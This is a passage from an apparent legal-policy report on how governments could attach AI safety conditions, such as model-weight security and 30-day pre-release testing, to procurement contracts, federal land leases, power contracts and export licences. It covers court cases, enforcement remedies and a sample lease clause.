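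The case arose from President Carter's campaign against inflation. Carter had asked all businesses to follow officially voluntary wage and price guidelines. Executive Order 12092 then required companies with large federal contracts to certify that they were complying. Unions sued, arguing that the President was imposing wage controls that Congress had not authorised. They won in the trial court but lost on appeal. The appeals court asked whether there was a "sufficiently close nexus" between the order and the Act's goals of economy and efficiency, and found one because contractors that held down wages and prices would probably charge the government less. Some agencies might have to pass over the lowest bidder, but the court accepted that lower inflation would save the government money in the long run.

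The court added that it was not giving the President a blank cheque. But the test's limits are unclear, because almost any rule that makes contractors healthier, calmer or more law-abiding might eventually save the government money. A 1983 law review note, quoted on the Medical and Public Health Law Site, described *Kahn* as giving the President "virtually unlimited" authority. In 1995 the Justice Department similarly advised that every court to consider the question had found the President's authority broad. Its advice supported President Clinton's order against contractors that permanently replaced striking workers. The appeals court that decided *Kahn* struck down that order a year later because it conflicted with federal labour law. A contractor condition can therefore pass the *Kahn* test and still fail because it conflicts with another statute.

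Another limit concerns defence contracts, which matter here because much of the government's interest in AI is military. A different statute governs much of the Defense Department's buying, and it has no "economic and efficient system" language, according to The Government Contractor's *How Presidential Power Over Procurement Can Be a Vehicle for Social Change* (2022). Presidents have nonetheless cited only the Procurement Act for orders that cover both civilian and defence contracts.

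### The contractor vaccine mandate

The courts gave this power its hardest recent test during the COVID-19 pandemic. In September 2021, President Biden ordered agencies to add a safety clause to their contracts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Order 14042 Requirements for COVID-19 Vaccination of Federal Contractors*, the clause required most contractors, and their subcontractors at every level, to follow federal workplace rules that required certain employees to be vaccinated by January 18, 2022. The administration's argument, which closely followed *Kahn*, was that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days, so projects would run on time and cost less.

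Three federal appeals courts rejected it. The Sixth Circuit refused to revive the mandate in January 2022 and ruled against it again a year later. The court read the Act as letting a President make the government's own system of buying more efficient, but not order whatever would make contractors' employees more productive.

The Eleventh Circuit reached a similar result in August 2022. JD Supra reports that it rejected the argument that the Act lets the President take any action that enhances efficiency. The court thought the Act allowed requirements about what a contractor delivers, but saw no sign that it let every agency base every purchase on the health of a contractor's staff. The court also found the trial judge's nationwide injunction too broad and limited it mainly to the parties in the case, according to Justia's *State of Georgia, et al v. President of the United States* (2022).

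In December 2022, the Fifth Circuit worried that if reducing absence from work were enough to justify a requirement, a President could order contractors' employees to lose weight. The court applied the major questions doctrine and found no clear authorisation from Congress.

The Ninth Circuit disagreed in April 2023, holding in *Kristin Mayes v. Joseph Biden* that the major questions doctrine does not apply to the President, and that the mandate would survive the doctrine even if it did. The judges reasoned that the government was acting as a customer and exercising "proprietary authority" rather than regulating. This is the best judicial statement of the case for conditions of every kind, but it carries little weight as a precedent because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the judgment after President Biden ended the mandate in May 2023, which left nothing to decide.

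Three appeals courts have thus ruled against the mandate and one for it, in a decision since vacated, while *Kahn* is still good law in Washington, D.C. These rulings don't predict how a court will rule on a different condition. In 2024 a Ninth Circuit panel held that the Act did not support President Biden's minimum wage for contractors, and in early 2025 the Fifth Circuit held that it did, though each court had ruled the other way on the mandate. *Navigating a New Judicial Landscape*, an article from the law firm Wiley, notes that judges now examine orders under the Act more closely, for reasons that go beyond the politics of any one case.

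An AI safety order would probably fare better in court than the vaccine mandate if it covered only the models the government buys. It would not impose a medical requirement on workers, and it would regulate what the contractor delivers, which even the Eleventh Circuit left open as a possibility. An order covering every model a contractor owns would be much more like the mandate. The government would have to argue that the theft of an unrelated model would eventually raise the cost of federal procurement. That might be true, but three courts rejected arguments that relied on this kind of long causal chain.

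### California tries procurement first

States also buy AI, and California tried to use its purchasing before it proposed stricter safety rules. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), signed on March 30, calls procurement one of the most powerful tools a government has to shape a market. It gave two state departments until July 28 to recommend new certifications in which companies that want state contracts would attest to their safeguards and explain them. The order names safeguards against harmful bias, civil rights violations, and illegal content such as child sexual abuse material. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not include the security of model weights or testing before release.

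The order set July 28 as the date for sending advice to the Governor, who could accept it or not, and any certification would have to fit within existing procurement statutes. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* (2026) overstated the order's effect when it predicted that the standards would control access to the state's market from that date. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) more accurately calls the order legally modest. Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* adds that the order lacks the force of law and does not tell agencies to revisit existing contracts.

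The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, mentions no certification produced in July. It opens with a long account of the state's achievements in AI policy, and credits the 2023 order on government use of AI with procurement guidelines, training and pilot projects. For N-5-26, it records only that the Governor had issued it and what it was for.

The September order also asked for recommendations by November 16 on amending the state's safety laws, including whether to place independent verifiers inside large developers' laboratories and whether to require a "kill switch" for frontier models. The resulting proposals, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout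 training, development and deployment. They would also allow the state to order an emergency shutdown. The state could not do most of this through purchase contracts. Within eight months, the Governor had moved from asking vendors to explain their safeguards to seeking the power to shut down their models, which only a statute can grant.

### Licensing exports

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the executive branch more discretion than any of the statutes above. It authorises the President to control exports of "dual-use" items (goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of controlled items and decides on licences. It can attach conditions to a licence and often does. It can also tell a single company by letter that a particular export needs a licence, as the Commerce Department did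 with Anthropic in 2026.

The bureau needs a control that covers the model before it can attach conditions to a licence. In January 2025 it added the weights of the most powerful unpublished models to its control list, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. Export rules also exclude software and technology that are freely available to the public, so they generally don't cover weights that a developer publishes for anyone to download. In advisory opinions going back to 2009, the bureau said that letting a foreign customer use software on a remote server does not, by itself, export the software. A licence condition on sending weights to a data centre abroad is therefore on firmer legal ground than one on serving foreign users over the internet from a data centre in Texas.

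Once a valid control exists, the Act gives little guidance on what conditions the bureau may attach. It explicitly prohibits one kind, but an administration has tried to get around that prohibition in the sale of AI chips to China.

### The chip payments

In August 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could have licences to sell its H20 chips to China if it paid the government 15% of the revenue. AMD, its main American rival, got a similar offer. In December, Trump extended the approach to Nvidia's more capable H200 chip and raised the government's share to 25%.

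Section 4815(c) of the Act forbids the government to charge any fee "in connection with" submitting, processing or considering an application for an export licence. A share of revenue demanded in exchange for a licence looks very much like a fee. The administration then changed how it would collect the money. On January 14, 2026, the President imposed a 25% import tariff on certain advanced chips. A day later the bureau issued a rule opening the way to licences for H200s and similar chips bound for China, provided that an independent laboratory in the United States tested them first. Without the testing requirement, the chips could go from Taiwan, where they are made, to China without entering the United States and incurring the tariff.

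The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (March 2026) finds it debatable whether the change satisfies the Act. Opponents can argue that the words "in connection with" cover a fee collected under another statute, and that the tariff and the licensing rule appeared a day apart because they were parts of one bargain. Supporters can reply that the tariff does not match the licences exactly, since it might apply to some chips for domestic use and would not apply to China-bound chips made in America. No court seems to have interpreted the ban. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that the change clearly fails to satisfy the Act because the government merely moved collection of the fee from licensing to customs.

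The tariff needs its own authority too. The President relied on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets him "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Supreme Court accepted in 1976 that this includes charging money. But the proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products, public agencies and several other uses. The tariff therefore falls almost entirely on chips bound for China, and taxing those does little to reduce America's dependence on foreign factories, the threat the President cited. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a court might see the scheme as adjusting imports in order to impose a tariff, when the statute allows only the reverse. Judges have traditionally given Presidents some deference under section 232, though *Loper Bright* may have weakened it.

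The Constitution adds a limit that Congress cannot lift. The Export Clause prohibits any tax or duty on articles exported from a state. The Supreme Court has read it to cover charges on things closely tied to exporting, such as shipping documents and insurance for export cargo, but not general taxes that exporters also pay. A charge is more likely to survive if it pays for a government service and roughly matches how much of that service the exporter uses, which a charge of a quarter of the chip's value does not appear to do.

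The first payment plan was probably safer under the Export Clause, because the H20s would have gone straight from Taiwan to China and some cases suggest that the clause protects only goods leaving American soil. Routing the H200s through the United States strengthened the administration's argument about the fee ban but weakened its argument about the Export Clause. The chips now enter and leave an American port only because of a rule made for that purpose. Dong treats the arrangement as an export tax under another name, while the Congressional Research Service considers the outcome uncertain. Judging by the exemptions alone, the challengers appear to have the better argument, because the exemptions leave the tax falling almost entirely on goods awaiting export.

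### Who could sue over the payments

An unlawful condition can last for years if nobody challenges it. To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the challenged action caused and that a court could remedy. Nvidia plainly has an injury because it makes the payments. But if it won, the government could refuse the licence, and Nvidia would lose the three quarters of sales revenue it now keeps. In January 2026 two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware over the arrangement, but they asked for its records and did not seek to end the payments.

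Dong identifies many possible plaintiffs further along the supply chain. Rival chip makers face new competition in China. Cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers may lose them. American AI developers must compete with Chinese ones that have better hardware, and American buyers of chips may wait longer or pay more. Even states might sue, because the payments reduce the profits they tax. Dong argues that the government would not have granted the licences without the payments, so any harm from the licences is also a result of the payments.

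The weakness in that theory is that a judge might strike out the charge but leave the licences in place, which would make a rival chip maker worse off than before. Dong can point to the President's statement that he wanted Nvidia to "pay us as a country something" in return for the licences, which is unusually good evidence that the charge and the licences were part of one deal. Chinese buyers could avoid the problem by arguing simply that they pay too much, but they don't want to endanger their supply. Many of the best-placed American plaintiffs depend on the goodwill of the department they would be suing.

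The bureau's decisions are also hard to challenge in court. The 2018 Act exempts the bureau from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how agencies make decisions. A plaintiff must instead raise a constitutional claim or show that the bureau plainly broke a specific and mandatory prohibition. Dong thinks the fee ban is such a prohibition, and that two earlier challenges to the bureau failed because they could not point to one.

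A safety condition would mostly avoid this problem because it raises no money. An official could still violate the fee ban inadvertently by charging developers for their own tests. A charge that only covered CAISI's costs might well be allowed under the Export Clause as payment for a service, yet still break the Act, which has no exception for reasonable fees. It is less risky to have the developer pay a private laboratory directly, as the chip rule does for its testing, because the government then charges nothing. Otherwise, CAISI should test at public expense.

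### Why conditions can be quick

Agencies normally make binding rules slowly because the APA requires them to publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to the important ones and wait at least 30 days after publishing the final rule before it takes effect. But the APA exempts any matter relating to "public property, loans, grants, benefits, or contracts" from these requirements. A department could therefore adopt a standard safety clause for all its leases without proposing it first. The requirements also don't apply to a term negotiated for a single lease, because it is not a rule.

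Using existing authority can be much faster than passing a new statute. Executive Order 14141 allowed less than six months from its signing to the choice of tenants for federal sites. The deadline under the vaccine clause came about four months after signing. New York's RAISE Act will have taken about a year and a half.

The exemption has gaps. A separate procurement law usually requires agencies to seek comment on a policy that would significantly affect contractors, and to wait 60 days after publishing it before it takes effect, unless urgent circumstances justify a waiver. Some agencies have committed in their own regulations to take comments anyway, and the Energy Department's founding statute contains separate rule-making procedures that its lawyers would need to check. Export controls don't need the exemption, because the 2018 Act directly frees them from the APA's rule-making requirements.

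Acting quickly also doesn't expand an agency's legal authority. The vaccine mandate was issued quickly, but three courts ruled against it because they found no authority for it in the Procurement Act. An agency that has time would often benefit from inviting public comments even when the law doesn't require them, since developers know more than officials about which security measures work, and a published record makes it harder to accuse the agency of acting arbitrarily.

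### What each role could require today

The Defense Department could already require both halves of the example duty on military land, for models that a tenant trains or stores on the site. Under the statute, the secretary need only believe that a term is good for defence or the public interest. The Energy Department could probably do the same wherever it has clear authority to lease the land. Neither department has tested in court a term that delays a product's public release, so the 30-day delay is the riskier half of the duty. Applying either half to models trained elsewhere would be even riskier.

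A power contract is a poor way to impose the duty. The TVA could try the security standard, preferably as part of its approval of a very large load, but it would have to defend an aggressive reading of a 1933 Act. The 30-day wait has almost nothing to do with electricity. The power marketing agencies have even less authority to attach such conditions, and Bonneville could not sign the contract. Anyone who wants to use public power for this purpose should ask Congress to authorize it explicitly.

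A purchasing agency could require that any model it buys meet the named standard and undergo 30 days of testing by CAISI before delivery. The example's wording goes further by delaying the release itself, so the agency would have to explain why the public must wait too. A presidential order imposing the duty on all contractors would have a fair chance of surviving a court challenge in Washington, D.C. and a worse one in the Sixth and Eleventh Circuits, while the outcome in the Fifth has become hard to predict. California could write the duty into its own contracts if its procurement statutes allow, though its Governor's order contained nothing so specific.

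The Commerce Department could impose both halves as conditions of an export licence wherever a valid control covers the model. The 2018 Act bans fees but has no comparable ban on these conditions, so a developer challenging them would have little to rely on except the Constitution. The licence could delay the model's release abroad until the 30 days had passed, but the developer could release it to American customers on the first day.

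## Write the conditions and the remedies for breach

An agency with authority to attach a safety duty still has to write terms that an inspector can check and a court can enforce. The most detailed federal attempt is section 4 of the Biden administration's Executive Order 14141, which listed terms for agencies to put in leases of federal land for AI data centres. The order is no longer in force, but an official who wants such terms again will probably start from its text and should know its gaps.

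### The safety terms in Executive Order 14141

The order addressed security both in choosing tenants and in writing their leases. Applicants had to submit a plan of proposed "lab-security measures", including controls on which people and materials could enter the site. Section 4(g)(iv) listed the applicant's safety and security measures, and its ability to carry them out, among sixteen considerations for choosing winners. The others included financing, labour standards, water use and experience with similar buildings. Security had no minimum score or particular weight, so an applicant with mediocre security and excellent financing could have won. The order also didn't require the lease to hold the winner to its own security plan. An agency could fix that by attaching the plan to the lease. Competition would then be quite useful, because bidders may offer protections that officials wouldn't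 have thought to demand.

Under the main security duty, in section 4(h)(iv), leases had to require tenants to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security. These standards would protect, among other things, any model weights that the tenant or others trained, obtained, altered, ran or kept on the site or while doing work there. A developer that trained a model in a private data centre and copied it to the federal one would have had to protect the copy on federal land. If a developer trained a model on the site and copied the weights elsewhere, it is less clear whether the duty covered every copy or only those that stayed, which matters because a thief will look for the worst-protected copy.

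The order told the Commerce Department to identify "available" standards and to develop guidelines for frontier training, but it named no standard itself. RAND's five security levels existed by then, but the SL5 Standard did not come out until 2026. A tenant signing in 2025 might have found that the required standards covered ordinary computer security well but hardly addressed model weights.

Section 4(h)(v) required the companies that owned or operated the data centres to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, "to facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" on models trained, run or stored at the site. Such memoranda usually record an intention to cooperate and create no duty that a court would enforce. A tenant could have satisfied the term by signing, then given evaluators limited access a week after release. The required terms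 also set no standard that a model had to meet in testing. If the evaluators had found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the terms would not have delayed its release or required the tenant to reply.

The testing term had another gap because the order allowed one company to own a data centre and another to train models in it. A cloud company could have signed the lease and the memorandum, then rented the computers to a frontier developer that had signed neither. The cloud company might have had no right to show its customer's model to anyone.

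Section 4(h)(vi) required tenants to report who was investing in the data centre and in the models running there, and to limit the involvement of anyone whom the Secretary of Defense or Energy thought it appropriate to restrict on national security grounds. It was presumably aimed at foreign investors, but its wording covered capital from "any person". The order set no ownership threshold, no deadline for reporting a new investor and no procedure for removing one. A rule that the Defense Department proposed in May 2026 could help fill those gaps. It would extend checks on foreign ownership well beyond classified contracts, though most commercial products would be exempt, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026). The National Law Review reports that contractors would have three business days to disclose a change that might put them under foreign influence, and would have to reduce the risk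 on a set timetable.

Section 4(h)(vii) required tenants to help the government use AI for national security, including through "regularly recurring assessments" of the security implications of models developed on federal sites. The order did not specify how often these assessments had to occur. The testing memorandum covered more models, because it also applied to those that a tenant only ran or stored on the site.

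The opening words of section 4(h) required the secretaries to impose all these terms only "to the extent consistent with their respective authorities" and with national defence, national security or the public interest. The order had to include the qualification about authority, but the law did not require the others. A secretary who thought that testing would slow down a nationally important project could have omitted the testing requirement and still complied with the order.

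The drafting also contained two wrong cross-references. Section 4(i) called for hardware rules that would build on the security requirements in 4(h)(iv), but it cited 4(g)(iv), which contains the selection criterion. Another paragraph cites 4(g)(ii) for a clean-power duty that appears in 4(h)(ii). Perhaps someone inserted a subsection late and forgot to update the references. Such errors do little harm in an order to officials, but in a lease the tenant's lawyers could use them to dispute the tenant's obligations.

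### Licence conditions for chips going to China

The January 2026 rule on chips for China is much more exact. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of an application to export Nvidia's H200 or a similar chip if the exporter supplies a list of certifications. Otherwise, the bureau presumes that it will refuse the licence. The exporter therefore has to produce the evidence before it gets anything, whereas a tenant under Executive Order 14141 would have received the land first and had to meet most of its safety duties afterwards.

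Some of the conditions are easy to check. For example, the total computing power of the chips an exporter sends to China and Macau may not exceed half the total it has shipped to American customers of the same product. The security conditions are looser.

The exporter must obtain a description of how the Chinese buyer screens its customers to keep military and other prohibited users from reaching the chips over the internet. The exporter must also list any expected cloud users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that model weights trained on the chips will not go to undisclosed users without the bureau's permission.

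That limit on weights has a different purpose from the one in the running example. It is meant to stop a Chinese company from passing a model to someone the United States distrusts. It does nothing to stop theft, because a company whose weights are stolen hasn't transferred them. It also requires an American exporter to vouch for what a foreign customer will do. The bureau may check the certifications by any method, but it would have difficulty checking this one inside a Chinese data centre.

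According to the rule's summary, the exporter certifies that the recipient "has demonstrated sufficient security procedures", but the rule's binding text only requires the exporter to "describe the physical security" of the recipient. An exporter could meet that requirement by truthfully describing inadequate security, although the bureau could then refuse the licence.

The strictest provisions concern the outside laboratory. It must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. It must have no financial interest in the export beyond its fee, and the bureau can disqualify it at any time. But the laboratory only confirms the speed, memory and other specifications of a sample of chips, and doesn't inspect the security of the data centre that will receive the chips. An AI safety clause could apply the same independence requirements to an inspector who checks security.

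### What critics ask for and what contracts contain

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, wants the Energy Department to keep offering land to AI companies. Its report *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) recommends security controls that "go beyond baseline compliance with commercial standards", because data centres that train powerful models will attract thieves and saboteurs. The report doesn't name a standard, but suggests that the department ask industry which practices would hold up against sophisticated attackers. This is a sensible start, since the companies know their own systems, but someone else still has to write the standard, which is the hard part of the drafting.

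*No Private Data Centers on Federal Land*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, calls for a ban on leases and easements for AI infrastructure, including the power plants and pipelines that would serve it. If a ban is impossible, the institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* calls on Congress to set strict terms. Public research institutions would own and run the data centres, with renewable power at every hour and monthly reports to a federal agency. Projects that drew on local water or power lines would need local approval, and a payment would replace lost property tax.

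None of AI Now's conditions covers weight security or testing before release. The conditions would make both less necessary on federal land, because frontier developers would no longer be the tenants. But those developers would presumably build on private land instead, free of any conditions. AI Now's argument about who should set the terms is stronger, because a condition written by Congress binds the secretary as well as the tenant, so an official can't drop it just because it is inconvenient.

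Actual contracts contain much less than either group wants. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, classified 3,771 provisions from 215 AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. It found that 77% were boilerplate, 5.3% dealt with transparency, 3.0% with cybersecurity, and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. There were about 113 cybersecurity provisions, or roughly one for every two contracts.

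Counting clauses doesn't measure their strength, and one good security clause may be enough. But the cybersecurity provisions in the study cover things like encryption, access controls and notice of data breaches, which mainly protect the customer's information. A state could have excellent terms of this kind without any promise about the supplier's model weights. In the study's separate collection of more than 600 state contracts, over four fifths came through one shared purchasing platform, where one state negotiates terms and others adopt them. Weak security clauses spread quickly this way now, and a well-written one could too.

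Congress has ordered something close to the first half of the example duty. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, reproduces a provision of the annual defence act. The provision requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems the department acquires, explicitly including their model weights, and to impose it on suppliers through procurement rules. The most stringent tier must give protection similar to that of national security systems, the computer systems the government uses for intelligence and military work.

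This condition is statutory, so it doesn't depend on the Procurement Act. But it covers only systems the department acquires, and it requires the secretary to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development. It also sets no deadline for the security rules themselves. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) found only a requirement to update Congress by June 16, 2026. Section 1533 of the same act requires a Pentagon team to finish a framework for assessing AI models, including testing procedures, by June 2027, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). A Senate bill would add reporting requirements for large AI contractors, although its guidance to them would be voluntary, according to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026).

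Someone also has to check the security. Congress wanted the AI framework to extend the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's scheme for verifying that contractors protect sensitive data. CMMC began with the defence act for 2020 and took until autumn 2025 to finalise. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reported that the Pentagon suspended its implementation on July 13, 2026. SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026) adds that the requirements due to start on November 10 are on hold while a task force reviews the scheme, but contractors must continue to assess themselves. An AI framework built on CMMC today would therefore rely largely on contractors' self-assessments.

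Mayer Brown also describes a June 2026 proposal to make civilian contractors follow the rules that defence contractors already follow for protecting sensitive but unclassified government information. This would help if a developer held such information, but it would not normally protect the developer's own weights, since those belong to the company.

### What the government can do after a breach

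In December 2026 the six companies in the White House's AI accord each pledged to do three things by December 31: hire an external auditor, form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards were to follow by January 31. These dates make it easy to see whether a company has kept its word, but the pledges are voluntary and no deadline applies to the auditors' work. A contract can attach a consequence to each date, and the usual consequences become more severe in stages.

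The first step is normally a notice and time to fix the breach, called a cure period. The traditional clause in federal fixed-price supply contracts gives a contractor at least ten days to cure most failures, though not a late delivery. A lease can set any period the parties choose. A cure period works well for an unpatched server or a missed inspection, but not for stolen weights or a model already on sale, because nobody can undo either. A safety clause should therefore separate breaches the developer can cure from those it can't, and should require the developer to report an incurable breach immediately.

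If the contractor doesn't cure the failure, the agency can terminate the contract for default, buy a substitute, and charge the contractor for any extra cost. If the contractor appeals and shows that it wasn't in default, the law usually treats the termination as one for the government's convenience, and the government has to pay for the work done and some of the costs of stopping. Terminating under a vague security clause is therefore a financial risk, which is another reason to name a standard.

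Damages are meant to compensate the government for its loss, which is hard to price here. A foreign intelligence service that steals a model may do enormous harm to national security without causing the contracting agency any financial loss it can document. If a developer releases a model without the 30 days of testing and nothing goes wrong, the provable loss may be zero. The parties can agree on a sum in advance, known as liquidated damages. Courts enforce such a sum if it was a reasonable forecast of the loss, but generally not if it is really a punishment. A drafter could base it on the cost of emergency testing by an outside laboratory. A sum large enough to deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would be much harder to defend.

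The government could instead ask a court to order the developer to keep its promise. This is the most useful remedy for the 30-day wait, if the agency learns of a planned early release before it happens. It is also the remedy most likely to provoke a free speech defence.

An agency can also exclude a company from future awards through suspension, which is temporary, or debarment, which generally lasts up to three years. Both normally apply across the federal government. Serious or repeated failure to perform a contract can justify debarment. But exclusion must be used to protect the government from an irresponsible supplier, and an agency head can make an exception for a compelling reason. A lease should state separately whether a breach disqualifies the tenant from other federal sites, because the exclusion rules were written mainly for contracts, grants and loans.

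An export licence carries stronger penalties. A company that breaks a licence condition also violates the export rules, so the Commerce Department can fine it up to twice the value of the transaction and bar it from exporting. A wilful violation is a crime. The government doesn't have to prove that it lost money.

### False promises

A developer might accept a security standard to win a contract without intending to meet it. The main civil law against this is the False Claims Act, which punishes anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment from the government. "Knowingly" covers reckless disregard of the truth as well as deliberate lying. A violator pays three times the government's loss plus a penalty of about $14,000 to $28,000 (in 2025) for each false claim. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

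That reward matters for AI security because a developer's engineers are likely to know about poor protection long before an inspector does. A whistleblower can also start a case that the agency would prefer to avoid, though the Justice Department can ask the court to dismiss it.

The Justice Department already uses the Act against contractors with poor cybersecurity. The law firm Freshfields describes a steady series of settlements throughout 2025 with companies that accepted security requirements but didn't do the work to comply. In one, the defence contractor MORSECORP paid $4.6 million. It had given itself a security score of 104 out of 110, and an outside consultant later put the figure at minus 142. The company didn't correct the record until the following year. The case was strong partly because the contract required a numerical score, which is far easier to prove false than a promise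 of "reasonable security".

To treat a broken promise as a false claim, the government has to show that the developer lied when it made the promise, or that it later certified or implied in a claim for payment that it was complying when it knew it wasn't. The lie must also be material, meaning capable of influencing the government's decision. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court called this a demanding test. If an agency regularly pays in full while knowing that a contractor is breaking a requirement, that is strong evidence that the requirement wasn't material. So if an official knows about poor weight security and doesn't object, the government may lose its best legal claim against the developer.

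*Kousisis v. United States* (2025) weakened another defence, that the contractor did not intend to cause the government a financial loss. Alpha Painting and Construction won contracts to repair a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia. It had promised to buy paint supplies from a disadvantaged business, as the contracts required, but that business merely passed invoices along for a fee. The repairs were satisfactory, but the Supreme Court upheld the defendants' convictions for wire fraud. It held that a person who uses a material lie to obtain money under a contract commits fraud even if the customer gets full economic value in return.

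Likewise, a developer that lied about weight security to win a contract could be guilty even if it showed that its model had worked perfectly. But *Kousisis* interprets the criminal wire fraud statute, so it doesn't directly decide cases under the False Claims Act. Courts had long accepted that obtaining a contract by fraud can make the later invoices false claims, and *Kousisis* makes it harder for a company to defend itself by arguing that the government got what it paid for. The ruling doesn't settle how much the company owes. The Act triples the government's loss and adds a penalty for each claim. If the model worked and the price was fair, that loss may be small, and the company would mainly owe the penalties.

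These laws also cover some benefits better than others. Each invoice a supplier sends the government can be a false claim, but the ordinary form of the False Claims Act doesn't fit a tenant, who pays the government rent. Another part of the Act covers companies that knowingly avoid paying money they owe the government. It might apply if the lease set a definite charge for a safety breach and the tenant concealed the breach. The wire fraud statute could cover a tenant that lied to get the lease, since a right to occupy land is property. It probably wouldn't cover a lie told to get an export licence, because the Supreme Court held in *Cleveland v. United States* (2000) that a licence a state had not yet issued was not property in the state's hands. That gap matters less because export law has its own penalties for false statements.

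### When the government needs the developer

An agency can easily threaten to terminate a contract before anyone uses the product. Later, it may have trained its staff on a model, connected its databases to the model and closed the old system. If the agency then discovers that the supplier released a new model a week early, termination would hurt the agency more than the breach did. The supplier knows this, so it has little reason to take the threat seriously.

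Kim and Kesari describe how state agencies lose most of their bargaining power once they sign a contract. The contracts they examined from an earlier data set lasted seven years on average. Michigan bought a system to detect fraudulent unemployment claims, and it wrongly accused tens of thousands of people between 2013 and 2015. The state didn't replace it until 2022, when it signed a ten-year contract worth about $78 million with another large supplier. Neither contract had meaningful provisions for independent audits. The comparison is imperfect because most state contracts are small and don't involve a frontier developer directly. But an agency that relies on one of the few companies with a leading model would probably find it even harder to switch suppliers.

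A landlord has a similar problem. If the Defense Department evicted a frontier developer, it would recover land with a vast specialised building on it, and it might interrupt services that the armed forces were using. Executive Order 14141 would have made such an interruption more likely, because the same paragraph that required recurring assessments also required tenants to offer their models to the government for national security work. The lease would have become harder to end as the government relied more on those models.

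Another defect of termination as a safety remedy is that it releases the developer from the duty. The company could then move its weights to a less secure private data centre and release its next model untested.

The agency needs penalties smaller than termination that it would actually impose, such as holding back part of a payment or suspending new training runs on the site. Shorter contracts also help. Kim and Kesari recommend "no test, no renewal", which lets the agency apply pressure when it has to decide about renewal anyway. The agency can also make the threat of termination more believable by keeping a second supplier ready, though it has to pay for that in advance.

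### A model clause

The clause below is for a lease of Defense Department land. In a purchase contract, it would refer to the models supplied instead of the models trained on the premises. The wording is invented, and the blanks are for decisions that depend on the site.

> 1\. This clause covers every frontier model that anyone trains, wholly or partly, on the premises, and every copy of its weights, wherever the copy is. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The lessee shall bind its customers and contractors on the premises to the duties in this clause.

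The words "anyone" and "customers" prevent a cloud company from signing the lease and then letting a developer that has promised nothing train the model there. The word "partly" stops a developer from avoiding the duty by finishing the training elsewhere. The clause covers every copy because a thief who steals one from a private data centre gets the same model. Covering every copy widens the condition, but it is still fairly closely connected to the land, which helped to produce the model.

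The threshold comes from California's law, so large developers already have to measure it. A federal alternative exists, but it would not work in a lease because a tenant can't plan around a threshold it may not be allowed to read. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that the President's 2026 order on voluntary testing uses a classified process to decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

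> 2\. The lessee shall protect those weights, and any other frontier model's weights while they are on the premises, to [named standard, level and version]. An independent assessor approved by the lessor shall confirm compliance before weights first enter the premises and once a year after that. The lessor may require a later version of the standard on 12 months' notice.

Naming the version tells everyone what the assessor will check. The level should be one that the tenant can reach by the date in the lease, because officials are likely to ignore an impossible requirement. The first assessment comes before the weights arrive, when the tenant still wants something and the government can refuse without disrupting anyone. "Independent" should be defined much as the chip rule defines it for laboratories, so that the tester earns only its fee from the deal. Because the lease itself requires the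 assessor, the inspection would still be required if a wider scheme such as CMMC were suspended. The notice period allows the required security level to rise during a long lease without surprising the tenant.

> 3\. At least 30 days before making a covered model available to customers or the public, the developer shall give CAISI, or any successor, access to the version it will release, as described in Schedule A. CAISI may shorten this period in writing but may not extend it. If CAISI reports a serious risk, the developer shall explain in writing before release what it has done in response.

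Evaluators need access to the version that customers will receive, because an earlier one may behave differently. Schedule A should list the kinds of access and the risks to test. According to NIST, CAISI prioritizes demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The clause can't simply refer to the government's voluntary testing framework, because CBS News found that it was still unpublished in September 2026. The clause includes "any successor" because the office has changed its name twice since mid-2025.

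The wait ends after 30 days even if CAISI hasn't finished, so delays at a small office with an uncertain future can't hold up a release indefinitely. CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The clause sets no pass mark because a power to block the release would be harder to defend in court. The written response goes a little beyond the example duty, so that a developer can't release a model after an alarming result without explaining itself.

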